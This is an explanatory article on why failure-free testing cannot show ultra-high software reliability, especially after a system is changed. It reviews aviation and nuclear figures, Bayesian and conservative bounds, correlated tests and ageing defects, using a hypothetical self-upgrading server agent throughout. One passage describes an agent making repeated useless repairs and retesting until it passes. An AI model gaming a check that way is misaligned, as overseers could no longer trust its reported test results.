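# Statistical limits of testing for showing that a changed system is ultra-reliable

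## The testing limit and the self-upgrading agent

The most direct way to measure a program's reliability is to run it under realistic conditions and count the failures. This works well for ordinary requirements, but the running time grows in proportion to the reliability an engineer wants to claim, and for the most critical systems it soon exceeds any practical test. Two papers from 1993 concluded that testing alone could not show, before a system enters service, that it meets requirements as strict as those for aircraft controls. Butler and Finelli used classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini preferred Bayesian probability, which updates a stated prior belief on the evidence.

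The testing limit applies again whenever someone changes a system after testing it. A self-upgrading agent, meaning an AI system that can replace its own code, weights or tools with a modified version, faces this limit repeatedly. Suppose such an agent looks after a company's servers around the clock. The version now running, the incumbent, has worked for two years without a serious failure. The agent has produced a modified version, the candidate, and has run it for 1,000 hours in a realistic copy of the server environment, where it passed every test. The agent must now decide whether to adopt the candidate.

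A thousand hours of testing without a failure almost rules out a defect that causes a failure every hundred hours or so. It is very weak evidence against a defect that causes one every hundred thousand hours, because a candidate with that defect would pass the same test 99 times in 100. It provides no evidence about a defect that does harm only after more than 1,000 hours of continuous running, or once a particular date arrives. If the company runs a thousand copies of the agent, though, a failure that occurs once in a hundred thousand hours per copy will occur somewhere about every four days.

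### Faults, failures and rates

A *fault*, or defect, is a flaw in a system's design or code, whether or not it has caused trouble yet. A *failure* occurs when the system does something wrong, in use or under test. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define an *error* as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. They call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and note that many errors never reach the system's outputs. For example, a wrong value in memory does no harm if the program overwrites it before reading it. A tester who watches only the outputs can therefore pass a program whose internal state is already wrong.

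Engineers use different measures of reliability for different kinds of system. The *failure rate*, written λ, is the expected number of failures per hour of operation, and it suits a system that controls something continuously, such as an aircraft. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance that the system fails on one randomly chosen request, and it suits a system that mostly waits, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Littlewood and Strigini show why the choice needs thought with the example of an American air traffic control computer with a permitted unavailability of 10⁻⁷, or three seconds a year. They note that a few long outages and many short ones could add up to the same total, though the short ones are probably more dangerous.

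If a program takes a steady K inputs an hour and fails on each with a small probability p, its hourly failure rate λ is very nearly K times p. Butler and Finelli give the example of a flight controller that reads its inputs ten times a second, or 360,000 times in a ten-hour flight. If the permitted failure probability for the flight is 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion), the permitted probability for each input is about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

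### Why a fixed program fails at random

Code does not wear out, and its faults are there from the first day. Butler and Finelli concede that a program, taken by itself, is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why it can still have a failure rate by separating the fault from the process that exposes it. A program that failed on a certain input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, but nobody knows when the next such input will arrive.

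If the server agent's candidate mishandles a disk that fills up just as a backup begins, it will fail every time that happens. The company will still see failures at random, because the coincidence occurs at random, and λ is how often it occurs on the servers. The case for using probabilities is stronger because, as Littlewood adds, some software failures are hard to reproduce in practice. They depend on conditions that are difficult to observe, such as what other programs on the same machine were doing.

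A program's failure rate therefore depends on the setting in which it runs. The *operational profile* is the distribution of inputs and conditions that the system will meet in real use. A test supports a reliability claim only if the tester draws the inputs from something close to that distribution. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood knew of no way to test a program under one profile and calculate its reliability under a different one.

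Someone or something, called the *test oracle*, must also decide whether each output under test is right or wrong. Butler and Finelli observe that this judging often takes much longer than the real-time execution it checks. A flight controller at least has a specification to check against, but the server agent's work is more open-ended. A change to a backup schedule may look sensible today and lose data in three months, and an oracle that inspects only today's result will mark it correct.

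*Failure-free testing* means running a fixed version of a system under realistic conditions and seeing no failure. Thomas (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?* that it takes about 200 days of such testing to show with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 hours, provided that the test environment is close enough to the real one and the tester detects every failure. That is feasible, but showing that a system fails no more than once in a million hours would take a thousand times as long, which is more than five centuries when testing a single copy.

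### Where one in a billion comes from

The best-known extreme requirement is civil aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. An appendix to *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on aircraft systems from the US regulator, the FAA, traces the figure to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the chance of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours. It estimated that about a tenth of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, so it set a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all the systems together. Checking that total required an onerous analysis of every hazard on the aircraft. The authority therefore assumed that at most a hundred kinds of system failure could cause a catastrophe, and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour.

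The figure is therefore based on a rough estimate and a round number of hazards. The FAA adopted it in 1982 and still uses it to quantify "extremely improbable", its term for a failure that no one expects during the total operational life of all aircraft of a type.

A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is hardly excessive for a fleet, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, although for one aircraft it amounts to one failure in more than 100,000 years. They calculate that with 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years, this rate gives a probability of about 0.1 that at least one such failure will occur. This is consistent with each aircraft flying about 3,500 hours a year, since the fleet then accumulates about 10⁸ hours, and 10⁸ × 10⁻⁹ is 0.1. The calculation covers only one system. If all hundred of the assumed failures were exactly at their limit, the same fleet would have about ten catastrophes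 on average.

Other industries have set comparable or harder targets. For a processor used in urban trains, the probability of failure had to be below 10⁻¹² per hour. By 2011, the proposed British version of the EPR, a new reactor, required a protection system with a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁹, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the Sizewell B nuclear station two decades earlier.

This scheme doesn't suit software well. The aviation figure, as Littlewood and Strigini quote it, excluded software faults. The FAA accepts that testing a complex system exhaustively may be impossible because no one can determine all its possible states, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. It lets manufacturers rely instead on development assurance, a disciplined process of specifying and checking that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences of failure get worse. Littlewood and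 Strigini objected that good practice is desirable but falls far short of demonstrating 10⁻⁹, and that a figure derived from a risk analysis ought to cover every cause of failure, including faulty design.

Some practitioners reject the idea of attaching probabilities to design faults because they think it wastes resources and invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a short look back at their earlier paper, take that view seriously but disagree. They reply that anyone who recommends one set of practices over another is making a claim about how often the resulting systems will fail, and that probability is the natural way to settle such a claim. This is a good reply, but they readily admit that it doesn't supply the missing evidence.

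### The limit is not one number

Summaries of the 1993 results often attach a figure to them. Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, describes a hard mathematical limit of one failure in a million hours. Testing cannot make anyone confident that software fails less often than that unless they were equally confident beforehand. The figure comes from an example in which Littlewood and Strigini imagine an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is prepared to test for only a thousand. The result depends on the gap between those two numbers, so an assessor who could test for a million hours would be in a different position.

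Butler and Finelli call failure rates above 10⁻³ per hour low reliability, rates from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻⁷ moderate, and only rates below 10⁻⁷ "ultrareliability". One failure in a million hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, is therefore only moderate on their scale, even though testing one copy to that level would take centuries. The bands are labels of convenience, and an earlier version of the paper drew them differently. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) ended the moderate band at 10⁻⁶ and left rates between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ unnamed.

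By 2011 other writers, some of them sympathetic, were crediting Littlewood and Strigini with a fixed limit of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ pfd. Littlewood and Strigini answered that they had never proposed one, and that applying the same limit to all systems "would be absurd". British nuclear guidance did bar anyone from assuming a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, but that was a regulator's policy. Littlewood and Strigini had worked out how much failure-free operation is needed to support a given claim at a given level of confidence. Whether that much operation is feasible depends on the system, the evidence available about it and what engineers already know about similar systems. For example, a nuclear protection system may consist of a few lines of code with no operating system, while air traffic control runs on a huge distributed network.

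Testing a system faster than it runs in service also shifts the limit. Butler and Finelli accept that if a system receives one input a month in service and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could in theory show that the system falls in their ultra-reliable band. They thought such cases rare and outside their subject, real-time control. Running many copies at once has a similar effect. A thousand copies of the server agent's candidate, running side by side for 200 days, would accumulate the hours needed, by Thomas's reasoning, to claim a rate of one failure in a million hours.

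Other doubts remain however many hours the tests run. Littlewood and Strigini observe that once fast computers make very long simulated tests feasible, confidence depends on whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted. The thousand copies help only if the simulated servers produce rare coincidences as often as the real ones do. And since no copy has run for longer than 200 days, a defect that appears only after a year of continuous running would not show up in any of them.

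### Reliable, shown to be reliable, and reliable after a change

These limits don't rule out extremely reliable software. Littlewood stresses that they concern what engineers can establish before deployment, and that some systems have gone on to show very high reliability in service. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. The evidence for that came from operating very many copies after deployment.

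Avižienis and colleagues define dependability in two ways: the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, and the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A system can meet the second definition before anyone has grounds to claim that it meets the first. At Sizewell B, experts reviewed the software of the primary protection system and agreed that the evidence supported a pfd of 10⁻³ but not the required 10⁻⁴. They did not establish how reliable the program actually was, only what the plant's safety case could claim. A re-examination of that case found 10⁻³ to be sufficient.

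A system that has been shown to be reliable may not remain so after a modification. The earlier tests were run on the old version, so their results apply to the new one only as far as someone can show that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour.

Engineering practice already reflects this. Avižienis and colleagues class every modification during a system's working life as development, with the same opportunities to introduce faults. For a modified aircraft, the FAA requires at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. That assessment may end in a simple statement that the analysis still holds or in a new plan for showing compliance. Thomas would repeat the testing unless a formal argument shows that the change cannot affect reliability. Littlewood, writing about repairs to safety-critical programs, says that there is no upper bound on the damage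 a bad fix can do, and that the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the fix. Under that rule, the server agent can count only the candidate's 1,000 hours and none of the incumbent's two years.

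## Theory: how much failure-free running supports a failure rate

Butler and Finelli begin by treating the program as a black box: a tester feeds it inputs, checks the outputs and looks at nothing in between. If the program fails on each input with the same small probability p, it handles n inputs in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Over t hours at K inputs an hour, this is almost exactly e^(−Kpt), because p is tiny and n is very large. Since Kp is the failure rate λ,

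P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt)

This formula treats every hour of running as equally informative, whichever copy of the program it comes from and however long that copy has been running. This assumption makes the arithmetic easy, but the most serious objections to the formula concern systems for which the assumption is false.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a tester wants to rule out a failure rate of λ or worse, and the program runs for t hours without failing. A program with exactly that rate would have survived the test with probability e^(−λt), and a worse program would have had a smaller chance. The tester picks a small number α, the risk of passing a bad program that they are willing to accept, and keeps testing until e^(−λt) has fallen to α. This takes

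t = ln(1/α) / λ

For a 5% risk (95% confidence), ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the test must last 3/λ hours. For a 1% risk (99% confidence), the test must last 4.6/λ hours. Going from 95% to 99% confidence therefore lengthens the test by only about half, whereas claiming a failure rate ten times lower makes it ten times longer. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the same multiples for users of IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems.

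The server agent's candidate has run for 1,000 hours without failing. At 95% confidence, this supports a failure rate of at most 3 in 1,000 hours, or one failure every 333 hours. The table shows how much failure-free running is needed to support lower failure rates at the same confidence, with all the copies running side by side.

| Failure rate to show (per hour) | Total hours | One copy | 1,000 copies | A million copies |
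|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours | 11 seconds |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours | 1.8 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years | 125 days |

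A million copies could reach the civil aviation figure in about four months, but the last column's apparent way around the testing limit leads to absurd tests in some cases. For example, running a million copies of a server agent for 11 seconds each would reveal little about it.

Such a test protects users well against bad programs, but it will also reject many that meet the requirement. A program whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing. A program with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit passes about 74% of the time, and to have a 95% chance, its rate must be nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

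If the tester allows one failure, the test has to be longer. The probability of seeing at most one failure in t hours is e^(−λt)(1 + λt), which falls to 5% when λt reaches 4.74. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour takes 4.74 million hours, or 541 years on one copy, instead of 342 years with no failures. Allowing two failures raises the total to 6.3 million hours. The tester must decide how many failures to allow before starting, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad program extra chances to pass. The calculation also assumes that nobody repairs the program after a failure.

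### Life tests and accelerated tests

Butler and Finelli also calculated how long a tester would expect to wait for failures from a system that is only just good enough. In a life test, the tester runs n copies, replaces each one that fails, and stops after r failures. If the mean time to failure is μ, the expected length of the test is μr/n. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. The expected wait for a single failure is therefore about 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten, 11,400 years with a hundred and 114 years with 10,000.

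A single failure is also poor evidence. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the tester stops at the first failure and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting a good system, the test will pass a system ten times worse more than half the time. Waiting for three failures cuts the chance of passing the worse system to one or two per cent, but the test would then take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

They thought testing 10,000 copies was unrealistic anyway, because the systems they had in mind ran on fault-tolerant computers so expensive that a tester could rarely afford more than ten. This part of their argument depends on 1993 prices and is weaker for software that can run on ordinary rented machines.

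Another way to save time is to feed the program its inputs faster than they would arrive in service. Let R be the time it takes to run one test input, K the rate at which inputs arrive in service, t the length of the mission and P the permitted probability of failure during it. The program may fail on about P/(Kt) of its inputs, so the tester expects to run Kt/P inputs before seeing a failure. The expected test time is therefore

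D = RKt / P

The product RK is the testing time needed to cover one hour of service. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second and needs a tenth of a second to run each one has an RK of 1, so testing it takes as long as flying it. If R stays at a tenth of a second and inputs arrive more slowly, D for the same 10⁻⁹ requirement falls to about 1,900 years at one input a minute, 32 years at one an hour and 1.3 years at one a day.

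Butler and Finelli doubted these savings. The application fixes K, and a system with infrequent inputs usually does more work on each one. They expected R to grow roughly as fast as K shrinks, which would leave D unchanged. The server agent would probably get some of the savings. A simulator can skip the hours when nothing happens, but a backup that takes forty minutes on a real server may take nearly as long on a simulated one.

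### Starting from a prior belief

A 95% confidence level means that a program with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular program's failure rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, Littlewood and Strigini had to start with what an assessor believes before the test.

They describe the belief about λ by a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, a and b. An assessor with parameters a and b is roughly in the position of someone who has already seen a failures in b hours. The test data then simply add to these numbers. After t₀ hours without a failure, a stays the same and b becomes b + t₀. The probability that the program runs for a further t hours without failing is

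R(t) = ((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

For an assessor with no prior knowledge, it is tempting to set a and b close to zero and let the data speak for themselves. Littlewood and Strigini found that this breaks down when the test produces no failures, because the resulting probabilities no longer add up to one. They instead used a flat prior, which treats every failure rate as equally plausible, and the formula became

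R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for a certain time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. The server agent's candidate has an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure, but only about a 10% chance of a full year. An assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion failure-free hours.

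This Bayesian result is close to the classical one. With the flat prior, the probability that the true rate is higher than λ after the test is e^(−λt₀), the same expression that gives the zero-failure bound. Littlewood and Strigini say the two approaches generally agree to within a factor of ten unless the assessor starts with very strong beliefs.

They admit that a flat prior is unrealistic, since nobody who builds a flight controller expects it to fail every few seconds. So they worked out what an assessor must have believed before a thousand-hour test to reach a million-hour median after it. The formula requires a to be greater than about 0.1. An assessor who started with a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, which fits, gave the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours before the test, and the test raised this to 50%. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, which also fits, the chance before the test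 was already 49.9%.

In both cases the test contributed almost nothing, and the conclusion came from the prior. The conclusion may still be right, because an assessor may have excellent reasons for a strong prior, but those reasons have to come from something other than the 1,000 hours of testing.

### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Few experts can honestly say that their belief has an a of 0.11 and a b of 837.2. They may only be able to say that they are 99% sure the pfd is below some figure. *Conservative Bayesian inference* takes a limited statement like this and derives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it.

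The method comes from Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They begin with a system that has answered 4,602 test demands without failing. If the oracle is perfect and the demands are realistic, the ordinary calculation supports a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. This still leaves a 1% doubt, which anyone calculating the safety of the whole plant has to decide how to handle.

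Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers deal with the doubt informally. An engineer who was 99% confident that a pfd was below 10⁻⁵ would claim only 10⁻³, and treat that as certain because it seemed so cautious. To check this reasoning, they looked for the worst set of beliefs that an expert could hold while still being 99% confident in the stronger claim. It has only two points. All of the 99% sits exactly at the claimed pfd, and the remaining 1% sits at a pfd of 1, a system that fails every time. If y is the claimed pfd and x is the doubt, the chance of failure on the next demand is then

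x + y − xy

With a doubt of 1% and a claim of 10⁻⁵, this comes to just over 0.01, about ten times higher than the supposedly cautious 10⁻³. Nearly all of that comes from the doubt, so a stronger claim would barely reduce it. To justify 10⁻³ without testing, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in a pfd of 10⁻⁴.

A modest amount of testing greatly reduces the worst-case chance of failure. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that the pfd is below 0.0005. The worst-case chance of failure is then 0.010495 before any tests and 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure. Before testing, the worst case is that the remaining 1% probability falls on a system that always fails, but such a system could not have survived 50 demands. The worst case after those tests is a 1% prior probability that the pfd is about 1 in 50, which is high enough to matter but low enough for the system to have had a fair chance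 of passing. As the tests continue without failure, this pfd falls steadily and adds less to the chance of failure.

But the result never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes. The expert did not say how their belief was spread below that figure, so the worst case puts all of it at exactly 0.0005. To support a better claim, the expert must state a further belief. Bishop and colleagues suggest the probability that the system has no faults at all, which they think experts can judge more easily than the chance of a tiny but non-zero pfd. Even if this probability is small, a long enough run of successes will support any claim.

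Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much more testing this caution can require. With a flat prior on the pfd, 4,602 clean demands justify a 99% probability that the system will handle the next 46 correctly. Salako and Muhammad then kept only the probabilities that this flat prior gives to three ranges of pfd, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and assumed the worst about how belief was spread within each range. Under these assumptions, the same claim required 46,861 clean demands. Similar claims about the next 500 and 1,000 demands, which also required 4,602 under the flat prior, required 49,322 and 51,882.

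The tenfold increase therefore arises because the assessor doesn't know the shape of their own prior beliefs. The case is also demanding, because a flat prior gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁴. An assessor with good evidence about how the system was built would start with a more favourable prior.

Under either method, failures during the test increase the number of demands required. With one failure, the flat prior requires 9,229 demands instead of 4,602 for the claim about the next 46, and the worst-case prior requires 52,320 instead of 46,861. With two failures, the figures are 13,855 and 75,760. These totals assume that repairing the fault has not improved the system. Salako and Muhammad, citing earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, note that this assumption is more cautious than restarting the count from zero after the repair.

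### If copies are cheap

An obvious objection to a testing limit is that software costs almost nothing to copy, so a company with enough computers could run many copies at once and test to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The objection is statistically correct, because the zero-failure bound depends only on the total number of test hours.

The mathematics also supports Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 reply about trust in the test equipment and the oracle, because extra hours of testing reduce only the uncertainty from having too few.

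The simulator's inputs are one example. Suppose real servers produce a certain coincidence once in 100,000 hours, the candidate always mishandles it, and the simulator never generates it. The candidate's true failure rate is then at least 10⁻⁵ per hour. A million simulated copies could run for 125 days without a failure, and according to the table, that would support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The claimed rate would be too low by a factor of at least 10,000, and running more copies would increase the error by lowering the claimed rate further.

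For this reason, Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the test, not just a similar one. They describe software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The developer's operating records would probably leave out maintenance sessions as irrelevant. If a customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will fail there repeatedly, even though the customer's inputs match the records in every other respect.

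They also describe a program whose developer had deliberately avoided relying on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. Nobody had considered the GPS signal an input, so nobody would have thought to vary it in a test.

If the oracle misses half of all failures at random, the tester needs only twice as many hours, because detectable failures happen half as often. But if it misses every failure of one kind, no amount of testing provides evidence about that kind. For example, the server agent's oracle can't detect delayed data loss if it inspects only today's result.

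### When one test resembles the next

The zero-failure bound also assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in the next. Running a thousand copies of a deterministic program on the same recorded traffic breaks this assumption, because it repeats one test a thousand times. Giving each copy different traffic helps, but the copies may still share a simulator that makes the work too easy.

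In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) asked what happens when an assessor is only fairly sure that tests are independent. Their model has two unknown quantities: the pfd, and the chance that a failure on one demand is followed by a failure on the next. If the two are equal, the tests are independent. If the second is larger, the tests are positively correlated, so successes and failures tend to come in long runs.

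In one set of calculations, the assessor gave a 5% probability to positive correlation and another 5% to negative correlation, in which successes and failures tend to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulated, the worst-case confidence that the pfd was below 10⁻⁴ rose to a peak and then fell towards zero.

This happens because a very long record without failures has two possible explanations. One is that the tests are independent and the system is good. Even a good system with a small, non-zero pfd should eventually fail, however, so a long enough clean record becomes unlikely under this explanation. The other is that the tests are so strongly correlated that the whole campaign counts as a single test. A system with a pfd slightly worse than 10⁻⁴ would pass that one test with a probability of up to 0.9999, whether the campaign contained a hundred demands or a hundred million. Since a longer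 record doesn't make this second explanation less plausible, it eventually becomes the more likely of the two.

Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the pfd claim they support. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, considered 100,000 tests without a failure and an assessor who did not allow for the system being fault-free. If the assessor assumed the tests were independent, they supported a pfd of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ with 99% confidence. If the assessor gave a 0.35% probability to the tests being positively correlated, the best supportable pfd was 0.1, about 2,000 times worse.

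These are worst-case results, which assign the doubt to the most damaging possibility. They show that a long failure-free record alone cannot rule out a system that fails one time in ten, and that the tester needs separate evidence about the simulator and the oracle. They don't imply that a tester with such a record should expect a failure rate that high.

If the system might have no faults, confidence levels off instead of collapsing, because a fault-free system would produce an endless clean record even without correlation. If θ is the prior probability of having no faults and φ is the prior probability of positive correlation, the worst-case ceiling is very close to θ/(θ + φ). With θ at 70% and φ at 5%, the ceiling is about 93%, however many copies run. To go higher, the assessor has to reduce φ by investigating the test equipment.

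A few failures can make a test record more convincing. If some tests fail and many others succeed, the tests can't be perfectly correlated, and the oracle must detect at least some failures. Salako and Zhao show that confidence can then grow towards certainty again, although this may take a great many more successes and the assessor's initial doubts must not be too strong. A tester can get some of the same reassurance with less effort by planting known faults in the program and checking that the test finds them.

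### Why many short runs cannot replace a long one

The exponential formula describes a system that has no memory. As Ladkin and Littlewood explain, if such a system has a mean time to failure of X hours now, it will still have a mean time to failure of X hours an hour from now. Copying works because a copy that has just started is as likely to fail in the next hour as one that has run for a year. A slow defect removes this property because its chance of causing a failure depends on how long the copy has been running or how much data it has built up.

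The simplest slow defect has a fixed onset time. If it appears only after 2,000 hours of continuous running, 1,000-hour runs cannot reveal it, even if there are a million of them. Candidates with and without the defect would pass equally often, so the results do not change the odds that it is present.

Other slow defects become gradually more dangerous with age. Engineers often describe ageing with the Weibull distribution, which has a characteristic life η and a *shape* that says how the failure rate changes. A shape of 1 gives the constant rate of the exponential formula. With a shape of 2, the rate rises in proportion to age, and the expected number of failures in a run of T hours is (T/η)², if a copy that fails carries on from the same age. For n separate runs it is

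n(T/η)²

If the characteristic life is a million hours, the expected number of failures is one when one copy runs for a million hours. If the tester instead splits the million hours over 1,000 copies, each copy runs for 1,000 hours and its expected number of failures is one-millionth. Splitting the test therefore cuts the expected total from one failure to one-thousandth. To get one expected failure from 1,000-hour runs, the tester would need a million copies and a billion hours in total.

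A footnote in Butler and Finelli offers a partial remedy. If the shape is known, the tester can convert the failure times so that they follow the exponential formula and then apply the usual test. For a shape of 2, the tester adds up the squares of the running times instead of the times themselves. At 95% confidence, one copy that runs for a million hours without failing then supports a characteristic life of about 577,000 hours, while a thousand copies that run for 1,000 hours each without failing support only about 18,000 hours. If the failure rate had been constant, both tests would have supported the same mean time to failure, about 333,000 hours.

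In practice the tester rarely knows how the failure rate changes with age. Data from 1,000-hour runs may show the pattern for the first 1,000 hours, but extending it to later ages is a guess. Long runs can mislead too, because some defects cause most of their failures soon after a program starts, and many short runs will find those faster than one long run.

Running inputs faster than real time helps with only some slow defects. If a counter overflows after ten million requests, a simulator that delivers requests a hundred times faster will reach the overflow a hundred times sooner. For a defect that depends on the date, the tester has to move the simulated clock forward, and has to remember to do this for every clock the program reads.

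A better solution is to limit how long the program runs in service before it restarts. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that when software returns to a fixed starting state at regular intervals, everything between two resets counts as one run. If the server agent restarted from a clean state every week, a thousand copies could complete a thousand runs in a week, each as long as any run in service.

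However, the reset has to be complete. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the Linux operating system deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help it generate random numbers, so one run can affect the next. A server agent would probably carry over a much larger store of data, including its notes, its queue of unfinished jobs and its records of past backups. A defect that depends on the size of this store will appear only once the store is large enough. The tester could save a great deal of time by starting the candidate with the store that the incumbent has filled over two years, although the candidate might have filled it differently.

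## Theory: what the old version's record says about its replacement

The incumbent version of the server agent has run for two years, or about 17,500 hours, without a serious failure. By the zero-failure bound, that record supports a rate of at most one failure in 5,800 hours at 95% confidence, while the candidate's own 1,000 hours support only one in 333 hours. If the incumbent's record counted in full for the candidate, the company could claim a failure rate about 17 times lower than the candidate's own record supports.

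Under the strictest standards, the old version's record does not count as evidence for its replacement. IEC 61508 accepts past operation as "proven in use" evidence only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, call this too harsh. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is only slightly less relevant to the new version.

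Other rules instead compare the new system with an existing one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route to market for a medical device that is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as it was before. Aghazadeh Chakherlou (2024), in *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment*, observes that guidelines on proven-in-use arguments don't specify how much weight to give the earlier record, which risks over-optimistic claims.

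The old version's whole record can't be carried over to its replacement, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to become confident that a repair had added no new fault was to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair. The testing limit therefore applies to the replacement too.

Makers of conventional machines can partly get around this problem through stepwise improvement. They find the weakest part of a trusted design, replace it with one that performs better in tests, and use a simple model of the machine to conclude that the whole has improved. If each version stays in service long enough to build a convincing record, a series of small steps could in principle lead from ordinary reliability to ultra-high reliability.

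Littlewood and Strigini accepted this argument only where the interactions between parts are simple and well understood. Even in a mechanical structure, reinforcing one part can shift strain to another that wasn't designed to bear it. In some large programs, fixes eventually become as likely to do harm as good. Littlewood and Strigini advised keeping interactions few, for instance by running separate functions on separate hardware and by making safety monitors as independent as possible of the systems they check. A server agent whose backup code is isolated in these ways could change that code and keep much of its record on everything else, but an agent that retrains the one neural network behind all its decisions could not.

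### Testing again after a repair

Littlewood and Wright (1997) showed in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* that even resetting the count to zero is not always the most cautious option. Their problem came from the protection system of a nuclear reactor, whose owner had offered to demonstrate a pfd of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence. That takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. If a failure occurred, the regulator would insist on a repair, and one proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the test.

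This ignores the evidence from the failure. A failure early in the test suggests that the software is poor, and repairing one fault does little to change that. Any system will also pass eventually if its owner repeats the test often enough. A system with a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ passes about once in 100 attempts, so an agent that made a hundred useless repairs and retested after each would have a 63% chance of passing at least once.

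Littlewood and Wright's first rule counts all the demands, before and after the repair, along with the failure. One failure raises the required total from 4,602 demands to 6,635. If the failure came on demand 1,000, the repaired system must handle 5,635 more without failing, which is a harder test than the original. If it came on demand 4,602, the last of the original test, the repaired system needs only 2,033 more, which is more lenient than starting again.

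Their second rule removes this leniency by stating the requirement as a prediction, such as a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will succeed. The total after one failure is then the 9,229 demands given earlier for a flat prior, so even a failure on the last demand of the first test leaves 4,627 still to run. The retest is longer than the test before it, no matter when the failure occurred. Littlewood and Wright preferred this rule for safety-critical systems. A user wants to know how likely the system is to get through the coming year, and a 99% confidence bound on the pfd doesn't give that probability.

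Neither rule gives any credit for the repair, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failures. But Littlewood and Wright admit that the rules are not cautious enough in one respect, because the rules assume that the true pfd stays the same throughout and so don't allow for a repair that makes it far worse.

The number of successes needed to make up for a single failure also depends on the reliability target. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that classifies driving situations as safe or unsafe. Suppose engineers have some prior confidence that the software's accuracy reaches a target b, and it makes its first mistake after a very long run of correct classifications. Under worst-case assumptions, the number of further correct classifications needed to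 restore their earlier confidence approaches b/(1 − b), which is 9,999 for a target of 99.99%.

### Confidence in improvement

To use the old record without trusting it completely, an assessor needs a probability that the change did no harm. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) call the old system A and the new one B, and define c, the *confidence in improvement*, as the probability that B's pfd is no higher than A's. Despite its name, c includes the case in which the two pfds are equal. They then apply conservative Bayesian inference to both systems at once to find the worst expected pfd of B that is consistent with c and with what the assessor believes about A. The assessor need not state any other belief about B.

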